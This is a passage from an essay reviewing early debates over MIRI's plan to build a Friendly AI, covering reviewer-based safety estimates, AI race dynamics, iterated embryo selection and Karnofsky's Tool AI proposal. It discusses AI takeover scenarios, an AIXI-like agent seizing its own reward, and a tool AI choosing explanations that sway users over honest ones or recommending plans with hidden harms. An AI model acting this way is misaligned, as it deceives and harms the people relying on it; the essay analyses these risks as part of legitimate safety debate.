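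Karnofsky thought the comment understated the danger. A formal definition of safety might not capture the programmers' values, or it might capture them perfectly and the values themselves might be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Even with good goals, the AGI might have a faulty picture of the world, and the fault might appear only after it had greatly changed its surroundings. By the institute's own arguments, a small error in the definition, the values or the AGI's picture of the world would probably be fatal. Karnofsky's main intuition was that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way, and this plan made the world's largest bet on an untested theory. He thought an AI that works as a tool was a safer goal.

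When Dai pressed the same worry in 2013, the institute's Luke Muehlhauser replied that he had always thought Friendly AI was "super-hard". He expected it to need enormous resources, including a far more thorough examination of philosophical arguments than philosophy departments carry out. He thought a non-profit had only a slim chance of building it before the rest of the world built AGI. But he asked whether Dai wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort to one with 40.

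Dai wasn't sure that he would. An AI that nearly has human values could be worse than one that is indifferent to people. A paperclip maximiser would kill everybody, but an AI with a detailed understanding of suffering and one sign reversed in its goals might keep people alive to make them suffer. Muehlhauser agreed that this needed more analysis. He also thought that working on Friendly AI was the best way to find out how likely such a near miss was, so he saw the objection partly as a reason to continue.

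### What a clean review can show

Karnofsky's figure seems too pessimistic if the reviewers are good. Whether it is depends on whether they all tend to miss the same things.

Dai had asked a related question in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), and a commenter suggested a method that publishers use. Two proofreaders check the same book separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same (the numbers are invented). The second has found half of the first one's errors, so her 15 are probably about half of all the errors in the book, which would make about 30. Together they have found 25, which leaves about five. If they had both found the same errors, the method would suggest that none were left.

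The calculation assumes that the proofreaders miss errors independently. If both learned the same wrong spelling at school, neither will mark it, and the estimate of remaining errors won't include it. Another commenter made this point about software, citing a 1997 paper by Les Hatton. Separate teams may be unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, but their mistakes aren't independent.

A second example, also with invented numbers, applies this to a Friendly AI. Of 1,000 possible designs, 900 have a fatal flaw. The team's methods can't detect a fifth of these flaws, and each of ten reviewers independently has a 50% chance of catching any of the others. The team rejects a design if any reviewer finds a flaw.

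- The 100 sound designs all pass.
- The 180 designs with undetectable flaws also pass.
- Of the remaining 720, the share that gets past all ten reviewers is 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, which is less than one design.

About 281 designs therefore pass, and 181 of them have a fatal flaw, so a clean review lowers the chance of a fatal flaw from 90% to about 64%. Using Karnofsky's hundred reviewers instead of ten barely changes this, because ten already catch nearly every flaw that reviewers can detect. But if only 2% of flaws were undetectable, a clean review by ten people would lower the chance to about 16%. Finding a new way to detect flaws therefore helps much more than adding reviewers who use the same methods.

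The example also shows how much Karnofsky had to assume. If a fifth of flaws are undetectable, he must have been about 98% sure of disaster before the review to still be 90% sure after it. Nobody had a way to measure the undetectable share. Dai now calls flaws that are hard to find and to make clear to others "illegible safety problems", which he considers a new phrase for an old idea.

Public review may reduce the undetectable share, because outsiders bring different methods and have their own reasons to look for flaws. In 2012 Dai described how cryptographers choose a standard algorithm. Dozens of teams submit designs and attack each other's, and other researchers join in. He thought this was a good model for Friendly AI but doubted that the institute would have enough people or money to follow it. In 2025 he said he would be more comfortable with the plan if thousands of world-class researchers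 had examined the design over years or decades. He argued that the institute couldn't have arranged this because it needed speed and secrecy. Even public review had failed for some cryptographic schemes, whose published proofs turned out years later to rest on a false assumption.

One commenter replied that the comparison proves too much, because people do build systems that are probably quite secure, even though the guarantees rest on unproven mathematics and cover only certain kinds of attack. Many amateurs are overconfident about their home-made ciphers, but that doesn't mean an expert can never know that a system is secure. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody can ever have good reason for confidence, but cryptographers learned how far to trust their methods by watching earlier schemes fail, and could replace each one that broke. The builders of the first Sovereign would have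 no earlier failures to learn from and no chance to replace it if it failed.

Commenters in 2012 suggested other ways to check the work, such as having software testers compete with the programmers, or having two teams argue for and against a design. Dai objected that each suggestion would at least double the project's cost and slow it down, while people who didn't care about Friendliness continued at full speed. The institute was also thinking about how to organise a Friendly AI team. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* includes an endowment for core researchers among its planned steps, along with advice from heads of university departments on running a team for advanced research.

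### Pointless or reckless

Dai concluded that a sufficiently cautious team would realise at the end that it couldn't justify launching the AI, which would make the project pointless, and that launching anyway would be reckless.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom the institute paid for years, thought a careful team could avoid the second outcome. He wrote that one of the main reasons to have a small team was that it could recognise its limits and abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire". Dai asked in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* why anybody should start if they could already foresee having to stop.

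One answer is that a team can't know in advance whether its design will be safe, so even somebody who thinks Friendly AI is probably a bad idea might want to investigate before giving up. Dai accepted this logic, but argued in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* that investigating was also dangerous. Researchers who have spent years on a theory don't want to hear that it's useless, and they may have grown attached to being the people who build Friendly AI. Even if most of them decide to stop, a few may disagree and leave to start their own AGI project, taking the dangerous knowledge with them.

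Muehlhauser thought Dai was worrying too early, since the institute was years away from recruiting a team. He hoped the research would show how hard the problem was, which parts outsiders could do, and which parts the institute should keep secret. When Dai asked what the research had shown so far, he answered "very little", because the work had just begun. He doubted that even Yudkowsky was confident enough to go ahead if evidence mounted that the attempt was likely to produce something terrible.

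In the 2025 discussion, a commenter argued for trying on the grounds that "if you don't solve it you don't build it." Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made a similar point in 2026. He thought it crucial that the institute's plan would fail gracefully. It began with understanding the theory of agents, rather than spending a lot of money and computing power on systems nobody understood. If the theory didn't work out, the institute would have nothing dangerous to launch, and if it did, the researchers would understand agency better and be less confused about what to do next.

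The institute did put theory first. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky summed up the mission as "just go do it", but the strategy he described was to find people who could map out the remaining theoretical problems, and the money to pay them. Oliver Habryka thinks later events also support Shulman. The institute did several years of confidential research, possibly in the hope of building an aligned AI itself, concluded that it wasn't going to work, and changed course.

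This is good evidence that the institute could stop when its research was going badly. Dai was more worried about research that seemed to be going well. A team with a finished theory and a flaw it can't see has no reason to halt, so Shulman's rule stops the 720 designs with visible flaws but not the other 180. Dai thinks everybody was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas "fell wide of the mark", because he believes the institute would have had a high chance of destroying the world if the ideas had almost worked.

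His evidence is mostly about Yudkowsky's character. Yudkowsky had claimed to have solved metaethics and had said he wouldn't "flinch from" trying to solve all the philosophical problems of Friendly AI himself. Dai had asked him how the others would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. A commenter who read the same exchange agreed that Yudkowsky seemed too confident of finding solutions, but saw no sign that he would mistake a bad solution for a good one. The old posts can't show who was right, because Yudkowsky never had a design ready to launch.

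### Whether anyone else would have done better

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued the other side in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, describing his reply as about 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocate. He said that building a superintelligence takes ideas more than computing power, that people are already finding those ideas, and that somebody will eventually use them.

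Byrnes then applied Dai's objections to a large international project, a sort of CERN for AI. He thought its procedures might be fairer, but it would still have to rely on disputed philosophy at best, overlook hidden problems, and leave some of its staff in a position to seize enormous power. He expected the result to be no better than if the institute of 2010 had built the AI, and probably much worse. If the project waited for everybody to agree, somebody else would build a superintelligence first. He thought the defects were real, but that any project that built a superintelligence would share them.

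Another comment argued that the institute had always presented its plan as very bad but better than the alternatives, so a list of its faults couldn't refute it. This weakens Dai's dilemma, because launching a dangerous design isn't always reckless. If a careless company is certain to launch an AI next month with a 95% chance of killing everybody, and the team's AI could prevent this, the team does better to launch the design with a 64% chance of a fatal flaw. But launching it would be a terrible mistake if governments can hold everyone back for thirty years while researchers look for hidden flaws.

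Dai's alternative is to raise human intelligence first and delay AI in the meantime. He also distrusts any argument that a team is justified in building AGI because somebody worse is about to, since people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless. This is a serious problem for Byrnes's defence, because if five teams each believe the other four are careless, all five have a reason to launch, and the first to launch may have no better a design than the rest.

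In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (2012), Dai was less sure what to recommend. He noted that the institute's critics agreed its plan was wrong, but some wanted to work on computer security and others on better laws, uploading, or making people more intelligent. Still others trusted mainstream AGI researchers or thought everybody should forget about the Singularity. Dai noticed that he was most optimistic about the technologies he had studied least. He concluded that he couldn't trust the critics, including himself, and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues were probably not much better.

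A commenter answered with a calculation. Suppose three critics each list ten of 10,000 possible strategies, and each list contains the one right strategy and nine others chosen at random. The lists cover about 28 strategies between them, so all three critics will almost certainly reject any particular bad one. But if each critic picks a favourite at random from their list, the chance that all three pick the right one is only 1 in 1,000. Critics can therefore be right to agree that a plan is bad while disagreeing completely about what to do instead.

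Dai replied that he hadn't meant to vindicate the institute. He was worried that people disagreed even about whether a given approach would help or do harm. Byrnes's challenge also remains after the calculation, because anyone who wants the institute to do something else has to choose one of the 28.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Finally, Dai argues that the plan did harm even though nobody launched anything. He thinks the institute could have predicted that its plan would draw competitors into the race, and names DeepMind and OpenAI as examples. He also thinks the plan left people who wanted a pause struggling to get attention and money.

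On DeepMind, he notes that Shane Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Legg co-founded the company in 2010 after Yudkowsky provided an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes objected that Dai was treating two of Yudkowsky's decisions as one, the decision to try to build a Friendly AI and the decision to tell as many people as possible that superintelligence would be hugely important and dangerous. An organisation could have had the same effect on Legg just by giving talks and making introductions, and work on Friendly AI done in silence would not have affected him.

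The 2000 talk is also weak evidence because Yudkowsky then still wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible. If the talk inspired DeepMind, the blame belongs to that first plan, not the one Dai is criticising. To show that the plan to build mattered, Dai would need an example of someone who started a company because they expected the institute to succeed and wanted to get there first, but he names nobody. Byrnes, who wasn't around at the time, guesses that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, expected the institute to fail to build powerful AI. He also points out that DeepMind's research went in a very different direction.

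The case is weaker still for OpenAI. When Sam Altman proposed the company to Elon Musk in 2015, he wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. If the institute contributed to the founding of OpenAI, it probably did so indirectly, by helping DeepMind get started. Altman's reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's "Someone has to do it", but he could have reached it independently.

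The effect of the publicity is harder to dismiss. Byrnes accepts that it may well have brought AGI closer, but it also helped create the field of alignment. He leans towards approving of the publicity, because people whose lives are at risk should normally be told. Dai himself had urged the institute in 2004 to do more to warn about unsafe AI.

In 2013 Christiano suggested judging this trade-off by comparing how much something speeds up serious safety work with how much it speeds up AI. He would tentatively welcome a ratio of two to one and call ten to one a clear win. He had once been satisfied with 1.1 to one, until Shulman persuaded him to ask for more. Nobody in these discussions estimates the ratio for the institute's publicity.

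The plan to build could also have sped up AI through the institute's research workshops, which it ran partly to find future members of its team. In 2013 Dai warned that the workshops might attract people who simply enjoyed the mathematics. Those people, he said, would publish interesting papers and attract others, and some would move on to making AI more capable. He asked Muehlhauser how the institute would get everybody to stop if it later decided that the work was dangerous. Muehlhauser thought a non-profit was unlikely to speed up AGI meaningfully. He was probably right about the workshops, because DeepMind's methods were very different from the institute's mathematics.

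## Raising human intelligence first and delaying AI meanwhile

Wei Dai's alternative to building a Friendly AI directly is to first find a biological way to make people much more intelligent, which supporters call intelligence amplification. Meanwhile, somebody would delay AI until the enhanced people had grown up. Those people would then work out how to build a safe AI, or think of something better. The plan also addresses hidden flaws in a design, since much more intelligent reviewers might notice some that nobody alive today would.

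### From Vinge's essay to Dai's plan

Dai credits the idea to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Most of his examples involved computers, such as chess teams of people and machines, better interfaces, and the internet as a tool for thinking together. He had hoped to find a clearly safer route but admitted that he hadn't. People carry millions of years of competitive instinct, and he suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than "one with a kernel based on fang and talon".

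Vinge thought delaying AI was impossible, so he didn't propose it. He wrote that even if every government were terrified of superhuman machines, the advantages of automation were so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

Dai, who had read Vinge in college, was more hopeful about delay. In his 2004 message to the SL4 list, he suggested that the institute study human cognition and plan for intelligence amplification so that it would be ready when the technology arrived. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), he wrote that cloning or embryo selection could produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. He suggested that the institute's supporters could invest in these technologies while trying to delay all significant AI efforts until the children were adults.

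Dai argued that below some level of intelligence, nobody has a realistic chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seemed barely clever enough to build an unfriendly one, so he thought it would be a surprising coincidence if they were also just clever enough to build a Friendly one, which is harder. He pictured the risk of accidentally building a dangerous AI as an upside-down U plotted against ability. The risk is low for people who can't build any AI and for people of very high ability, who can see what would go wrong. It is greatest in between, where he feared humanity was.

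He also thought enhancement had a better chance of arriving in time. A Friendly AI team has to finish before its careless rivals, even though its job is at least as hard. Making people smarter is a separate problem and could turn out to be easier than building either kind of AI.

One commenter doubted that a fixed threshold exists, because what people can build depends on accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence. A species just clever enough to invent windmills might eventually build space shuttles if its civilisation survived and kept doing science. Dai replied that he had a limited period in mind. He argued that if AGI is more than a hundred years away, enhancement or brain emulation will probably come first without any special effort, so the choice matters only if AGI comes sooner. The threshold then depends partly on the time available, since ordinary people may be able to solve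 the problem but not soon enough.

Another commenter asked for evidence that researchers of von Neumann's ability would even double the chance that the first AGI was Friendly. Dai had none, but he expected that if the job was too risky even for them, they would realise it and look for a more indirect way, such as making people cleverer still.

### How iterated embryo selection would work

Doctors can already test embryos during fertility treatment and choose which to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most about 9 IQ points. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so their variance is 225. Suppose the genetic variants that a test can read explain a third of that, or 75. About half of this variance occurs between siblings,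 so the standard deviation among a family's embryos is the square root of 37.5, or about 6 points. The best of ten embryos will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the family's mean, a gain of about 9 points.

Predictions from real data were much worse than this limit. A commenter on *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* estimated that the best genetic study of 2013 would give less than 3 points. Parents could repeat the selection in every generation, but a large change would take centuries.

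Carl Shulman (2009), in *What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?*, proposed a way to avoid most of the wait. His answer appeared on The Uncertain Future, a forecasting website that the institute ran, where the *Frequently Asked Questions* page called the technique "a low-tech path to relatively extreme genetic enhancement". Its usual name is iterated embryo selection, and it repeats a short cycle in the laboratory:

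1. Technicians read the genes of a batch of embryos and choose those with the highest predicted scores.
2. They take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which mature in six months or less.
3. They combine the new eggs and sperm to make the next batch of embryos, and start again.

Only embryos from the last batch become children. Ten rounds would take about five years, compared with two or three centuries if each generation had to grow up. Commenters later found that Haley and Visscher had already described the same scheme for breeding animals in a 1998 paper. Shulman and the institute applied it to human intelligence.

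Nobody knows how large the gains would be. The physicist Steve Hsu speculated about improvements of 30 or 40 standard deviations, pointing to what breeders had achieved with farm animals. Shulman warned against putting much trust in this. The standard deviation of the genetic effects that add together is closer to 10 IQ points than 15, and genes that help separately may help less in combination. Farmers also bred for traits that had little value in the wild, such as enormous milk production, so evolution had left easy gains in those traits, but it had probably left fewer in intelligence.

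The method depends on turning human stem cells into working eggs and sperm. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that the first baby from such cells would be born by 2033. The page also lists surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that people were similarly unenthusiastic about in vitro fertilisation (IVF) before the first IVF birth in 1978, and that approval then rose dramatically.

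Iterated selection shortens every generation except the last, because a child still needs perhaps 25 years to become a useful researcher. If the laboratory rounds take five years, the first enhanced team would start work about thirty years after the technique became available, and would still have to solve the alignment problem. A baby born in 2033 would be 25 in 2058. If carelessly built AGI arrives before then, the plan fails however well the biology works, so its supporters have to slow AI development or hope that it is slow anyway.

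### Why a delay is hard to arrange

In 2011, Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at InhibOx, examined this difficulty by comparing a race for AI with the race for nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and the delay didn't leave it permanently helpless. But if AI greatly speeds up research, a country only months behind may fall many generations behind in technology. The leader might then be able to disarm even a nuclear-armed rival, which gives every state a strong reason to be first and to fear anyone else being first.

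The benefits go mainly to the winner, while an accident could kill everybody. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of ten countries can cut back on safety to raise its own chance of winning by ten percentage points, but doing so adds one point to the risk of extinction. A government may think this is a good trade if it badly wants to win or dreads losing. If all ten do it, nobody's chance of winning improves and the risk of extinction rises by ten points. Shulman and Armstrong added that the countries least worried about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead.

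A treaty would therefore benefit everybody more than nuclear treaties do, but it would be harder to enforce. Nuclear inspectors can look for rare radioactive materials and large specialised plants, whereas Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Checking compliance would mean extremely intrusive monitoring of both. A country that secretly sets off an intelligence explosion may also become too powerful for other states to punish, unlike one that secretly builds a nuclear bomb. Governments would have to give up large, immediate benefits from AI to avoid a danger that many of them considered distant.

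These obstacles are worse for a plan that has to wait for children to grow up. An agreement that holds for five years might give researchers time to finish a safety test, but children from embryos selected the year before would still be too young to help. The institute's present campaign for a halt faces the same problem of making an agreement last. Shulman and Armstrong saw one possible way out, in which early AI systems might help whoever controlled them enforce safety rules on everyone else. Dai's plan couldn't rely on this, because it tries to stop anyone from building such systems before the enhanced people are ready.

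### Copying brains instead of raising children

Whole brain emulation could avoid the wait for a child to grow up. If engineers can scan an adult researcher's brain and run it as software, the copy already has the researcher's training. They can then make more copies, run them faster, and perhaps improve them. Dai listed this as another version of his strategy. A commenter on *SIAI’s Short-Term Research Program* thought there was no hope of reaching a provably Friendly AI before somebody else built AGI. His first wish instead was for brain uploads to arrive before AGI.

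Speed alone may not be enough. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years of its own time, would ever arrive at a human insight. If Dai is right that people are below a threshold, a fast copy of an ordinary researcher is below it too, and someone will have to enhance the copy. But a thousand extra years of thought may be enough if the windmill argument is right.

Work on brain emulation could also lead to the unsafe AI it is meant to prevent. People who learn how brains compute might build an AI on the same principles before they can copy any particular person, with no guarantee that it would have human values. One commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's series of posts about AI strategy, which began in 2012, therefore recommended developing brain scanning first and concentrating on complete copies of real people. Later, the institute considered emulation as a possible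 task for a limited AI.

Dai and Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, disagreed about what Friendly AI researchers should do before emulation arrives. Nesov wanted them to start their research in the open. He accepted that this might bring a dangerous AI sooner, but estimated that starting early would raise the chance of ever getting a Friendly AI from about 3% to about 5%.

Dai objected that open research could ruin a better opportunity later. If emulated researchers would have a 20% chance of success, and early research added a 2% chance of its own but cut theirs to 15% by speeding up dangerous AI, starting early would lower the overall chance of success. Nesov agreed with the logic but thought the later chance was also tiny, because whoever first had fast emulations could use them to build an unfriendly AI very quickly, and a Friendly AI project would have to win that race too.

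Dai suggested a compromise in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*. Researchers could work on metaethics, which would help only people who cared what an AI valued, and avoid subjects that would help any AI builder, such as reasoning under logical uncertainty. He doubted that they could work on those subjects and keep the results secret for long.

### Whether more geniuses would make the world safer

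Yudkowsky considered enhancement in his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, and tentatively rejected it. He compared it to enlarging a bird until it could do the work of a Boeing 747, when building the aeroplane from scratch might be easier. He thought working on Friendly AI would do no harm if AI was much harder than enhancement, but waiting for enhanced people "could be fatal" if AI was easier. Deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help only in a small range of cases. He said he had no strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and that he might change jobs if somebody found a good way to enhance people.

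Dai replied that the range might not be so small. Careless AI could be about as hard as enhancement, and Friendly AI could be much harder than both. The institute would then be taking people and money away from enhancement, the plan that could work in time, while making careless AI more likely to come first.

Muehlhauser took up the question later in his series. Dai thinks this was a reply to him and to Justin Shovelain, who had written a similar case for enhancement. Muehlhauser doubted that Friendly AI needed a team of people with IQs above 200. He guessed that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could solve it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing anybody. If they failed, he thought it would probably be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't convinced that these kept improving with IQ at the top of the range. He also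 considered restricting enhancement technology to Friendly AI researchers. This seemed very difficult unless the technology had a drawback that only the most devoted would accept, such as a 10% risk of cancer.

His main worry was that enhancement would speed up science and economic growth in general. The institute's forecasting site had already noted in *Question 9* that any form of intelligence amplification could do this. MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced Shulman and Bostrom's study of embryo selection, suggested that a larger supply of talent may help AGI more than Friendly AI, because many people can work on different parts of AGI at once, while Friendly AI is harder to divide up. Shulman had suggested an effect in the other direction, that cleverer designers might rely more on understanding an AI and less on faster computers and accumulated experience. Muehlhauser thought this was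 probably true but too small to matter.

In his 2025 comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Steven Byrnes took as his default assumption that raising human intelligence would bring the same AI disaster sooner. He said that most of today's geniuses don't work on making AI safe, and that they have probably done more to advance dangerous AI than to advance safety. He expected a world with more geniuses to make faster progress on both.

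Suppose that dangerous AI needs another 30 years of work at today's pace and safe AI needs 50. If new geniuses double the speed of everything, dangerous AI arrives in 15 years and safe AI in 25, so dangerous AI still comes first. If they double the speed of AI research in general but make safety research four times as fast, safe AI arrives first, after 12.5 years. For safe AI to come first, enhancement therefore has to help safety considerably more than it helps everything else.

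Dai had argued for this in 2011, on the grounds that cleverer people would see the danger more easily and be less tempted to skip the extra work of making an AI safe, because it would seem smaller to them. To Byrnes, raw intelligence and good judgement about AI risk seem largely unrelated among the people he observes. He also doesn't expect a few thousand geniuses to replace the politicians and executives who make the important decisions, since millions of people are already cleverer than some of those in charge.

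Embryo selection might in principle favour good judgement as well as intelligence. Byrnes had some sympathy with this idea but said the science didn't exist yet. In December 2025 he added that even if it did, he saw no reason to expect parents to choose children who would reduce the risk more often than children who would increase it. A commenter under Dai's 2011 post had raised a similar worry, writing that getting the super-smart people to care about AI risk "is itself an alignment problem".

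Byrnes's argument is weaker if the delay works. If governments stop dangerous AI research for 30 years while ordinary people continue working on safety, then at the end of the delay in the example, dangerous AI still needs 30 years of work and safe AI only 20. Safe AI then comes first without any enhanced people. They are essential only if Dai's threshold is real, or if ordinary researchers would finish a flawed design without ever noticing the flaw. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post made the second point, asking how often a team that believes it has built a Friendly AI would be right, and whether a team with higher IQs would be right more often. I think this is the better reason for enhancement, but neither side had evidence about how much higher intelligence would help.

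### Why so few people worked on it

In 2011 the idea seemed to have support. Shovelain told Dai that most of the two dozen people who had seen his draft agreed with it or nearly did, and Dai was surprised that hardly anybody was arguing for AI first. The institute's visiting fellows had also been working on intelligence amplification, according to a comment in notes of a conversation with GiveWell (2011). But Dai doesn't recall any online discussion of Shovelain's document after that year.

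In 2025, Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI directly had discouraged people, many of whom deferred to him on strategy, though Dai said he had no direct evidence for this. Dai had also stopped pressing the case, partly because he thought others were better suited to it and Shovelain seemed to be making progress. Oliver Habryka reread the old debates and agreed that some people had argued explicitly against human enhancement, which now looked to him like a much better bet than building an AI. But he credited Yudkowsky with saying openly that he might be wrong.

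Other participants offered different explanations. One thought the idea spread badly because it sounds like eugenics, shocks people's grandmothers, and brings no quick benefit to those who work on it. Another replied that this might explain the public's reaction but shouldn't have stopped a community used to unpopular ideas. That commenter remembered Yudkowsky as thinking enhancement was good but happening to work on something else. Between 2011 and 2021 the commenter would have said much the same about their own work, but now considers this a mistake because almost nobody was seriously working on enhancement. When the commenter told people in recent years that enhancement needed talent and money, some assumed MIRI was already working on it.

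## AI that only answers: Tool AI and Oracles

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Holden Karnofsky doubted that even a hundred reviewers could make a Friendly AI safe to switch on, and he suggested an alternative. He argued that an AGI doesn't have to act in the world. It could work out what people might do, show them the results, and leave the decision to them. He called such an AI a tool, in contrast to an agent, which acts on its own conclusions.

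Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore the advice, and deceiving drivers wouldn't help the program do its task. He thought that practically all software could run this way. Even IBM's Watson, which had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with a score for each.

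### The same calculation with a different last step

Karnofsky had sketched the design a year earlier in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. The program that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed would work like this:

1. It turns the user's request into a utility function.
2. It takes each possible action and predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data.
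3. It uses the utility function to score that outcome, and remembers the best action so far.
4. When it has been through all the actions, it reports the best one and displays its likely consequences.

If *D* is the data, *f* the prediction function and *U* the score, the program searches for the action *a* with the highest *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)). A tool displays this action, whereas an agent carries it out. The earlier steps are the same, and Karnofsky thought programmers could usually choose which last step to write. He thought it was a mistake to say that a tool "wants" anything, because none of its instructions tells it to bring about the outcome.

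In this design, only the prediction function has to do something that people and computers couldn't do in 2011. Karnofsky guessed that researchers would build it by working out how humans make predictions and running the same method on better hardware with more data.

In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of his critique, he complained that the institute had assumed an AGI must be an agent and had published almost no argument for this. He thought that by encouraging people to build Friendly agents, the institute was in effect recommending a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development. He also thought a tool could help people think through the problem of Friendliness and test an AI's goals before anybody gave them to an agent. It might be so useful for this, in his view, that all the earlier theory would become irrelevant.

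People had already given Karnofsky several reasons why tools wouldn't work. Some thought an AGI would have to rewrite itself and would become an agent in the process. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop, and the result would be a better tool. Others worried that a tool would do something dangerous to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and tell its users what else would be worth collecting.

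He took more seriously the argument that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. But he said that someone reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power wouldn't wait for a theory of Friendliness either, and that the right response would be security measures to stop them.

Karnofsky had told Tallinn that he worried more about a person using a tool AI to take over the world than about the AI doing so. Its owner could ask it for superweapons, and the first unscrupulous person to switch one on would probably win. He also thought a team with a powerful tool might take control of the world's resources and stop anyone else from developing AI. So a tool's owners must decide what to do about other projects, and everyone else's safety depends on who they are.

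### Yudkowsky's reply

Luke Muehlhauser conceded in a comment that the institute had never addressed the point clearly in writing. Yudkowsky, who wrote the full reply, didn't accept that this was negligent. I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge, Isaac Asimov and the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had thought about intelligent machines without settling on tools as the obvious answer. Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard had each told the institute that the obvious answer was something else. Yudkowsky also doubted that most software gives advice. People notice the programs that talk to them, but computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without the user's approval.

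His technical objections were about steps that sound easy in English. The loop goes through every possible action, which no computer can do. A plan with 20 steps and 10 options at each has 10<sup>20</sup> versions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to go through them. A real planner must use shortcuts to decide which plans to look at, as Google Maps does with routes, so the plan it finds depends on the shortcuts as well as on what the user wanted.

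A planner better than people would also have to do original research. Computer scientists needed about thirty years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position. They did it by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing programs that search in ways a human brain can't. An AI that makes discoveries like this has to invent and run new methods, so it does a lot before anyone sees a plan to approve.

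Showing the plan to a person is also difficult. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A tool might predict that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, and scientists might have no way to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The builders could require plans that the user can understand. But then the program would be searching for explanations that have the right effect on the user, and the highest-scoring one may not be the most honest.

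### A plan with a hidden cost

A tool can do harm without deceiving anyone, as this example with invented numbers shows. A health ministry asks a tool for the best way to fight a disease that infects 100,000 people a year. The tool scores a million plans, all within a fixed budget, by how few infections it predicts for the next year.

- 999,000 of the plans have no serious side effects. The best is an ordinary vaccine that would leave 20,000 infections.
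- The other 1,000 use an engineered protein that protects people better but slowly destroys their kidneys. The best of these would leave 500 infections.

Nobody asked about kidneys, so the score doesn't account for them, and the tool displays the best plan that uses the protein. The tool accurately reports the cost, the doses and the 500 infections. The ministry's scientists can read the genetic sequence, but they can't tell from it what the protein will do to a kidney over ten years. A one-year trial goes very well, and the ministry vaccinates the whole country.

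Only one plan in a thousand was dangerous, so a plan chosen at random would almost certainly have been safe. The tool chose a dangerous one because the protein gets its extra points by sacrificing something the score leaves out. A stronger search makes this more likely. A weak tool that looked at only 100 random plans would have had about a 10% chance of finding a dangerous one. The strong tool looked at all of them, so it was certain to recommend a dangerous one.

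Karnofsky's answer would be to change the request and run the tool again, which works for any side effect that somebody thinks of. This works very well for Google Maps, because a driver soon notices a bad route and can turn round, but much less well for long, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them. A commenter on his critique thought most of the benefit of an AGI would come from plans like these.

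The ministry is still somewhat better off with a tool than with an agent, which might have distributed the protein without a trial. Yudkowsky didn't deny that a tool could be safer, but he argued that calling the program a tool doesn't make the mathematics much easier to design. Its builders still have to specify what counts as a good outcome and how the program finds plans, and he would have recruited nearly the same team for the job.

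### How Karnofsky's view changed

Karnofsky answered by trying to turn a known design, AIXI, into a tool. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, and people at the institute believed it would kill its users to get control of its own reward. It makes predictions by combining an enormous range of programs.

Yudkowsky pointed out that these programs predict only the ones and zeros that AIXI will receive. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as something no human has imagined, so nobody could inspect the programs to find out what AIXI expects to happen to people.

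Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't think as he does either, and its designers still managed to make its output clear. Yudkowsky thought this comparison was hopeless, because Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. He mentioned the program that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to work out why it made a particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out.

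By the end of the exchange, Karnofsky found it plausible that AGI would need a substantially different approach from normal software. This was a concession, because in May he had said that tools should be the default picture of how AGI will work. But he still wanted the institute to explain what the differences would be and why they meant that people had to prove an AI safe before running it.

### Oracles

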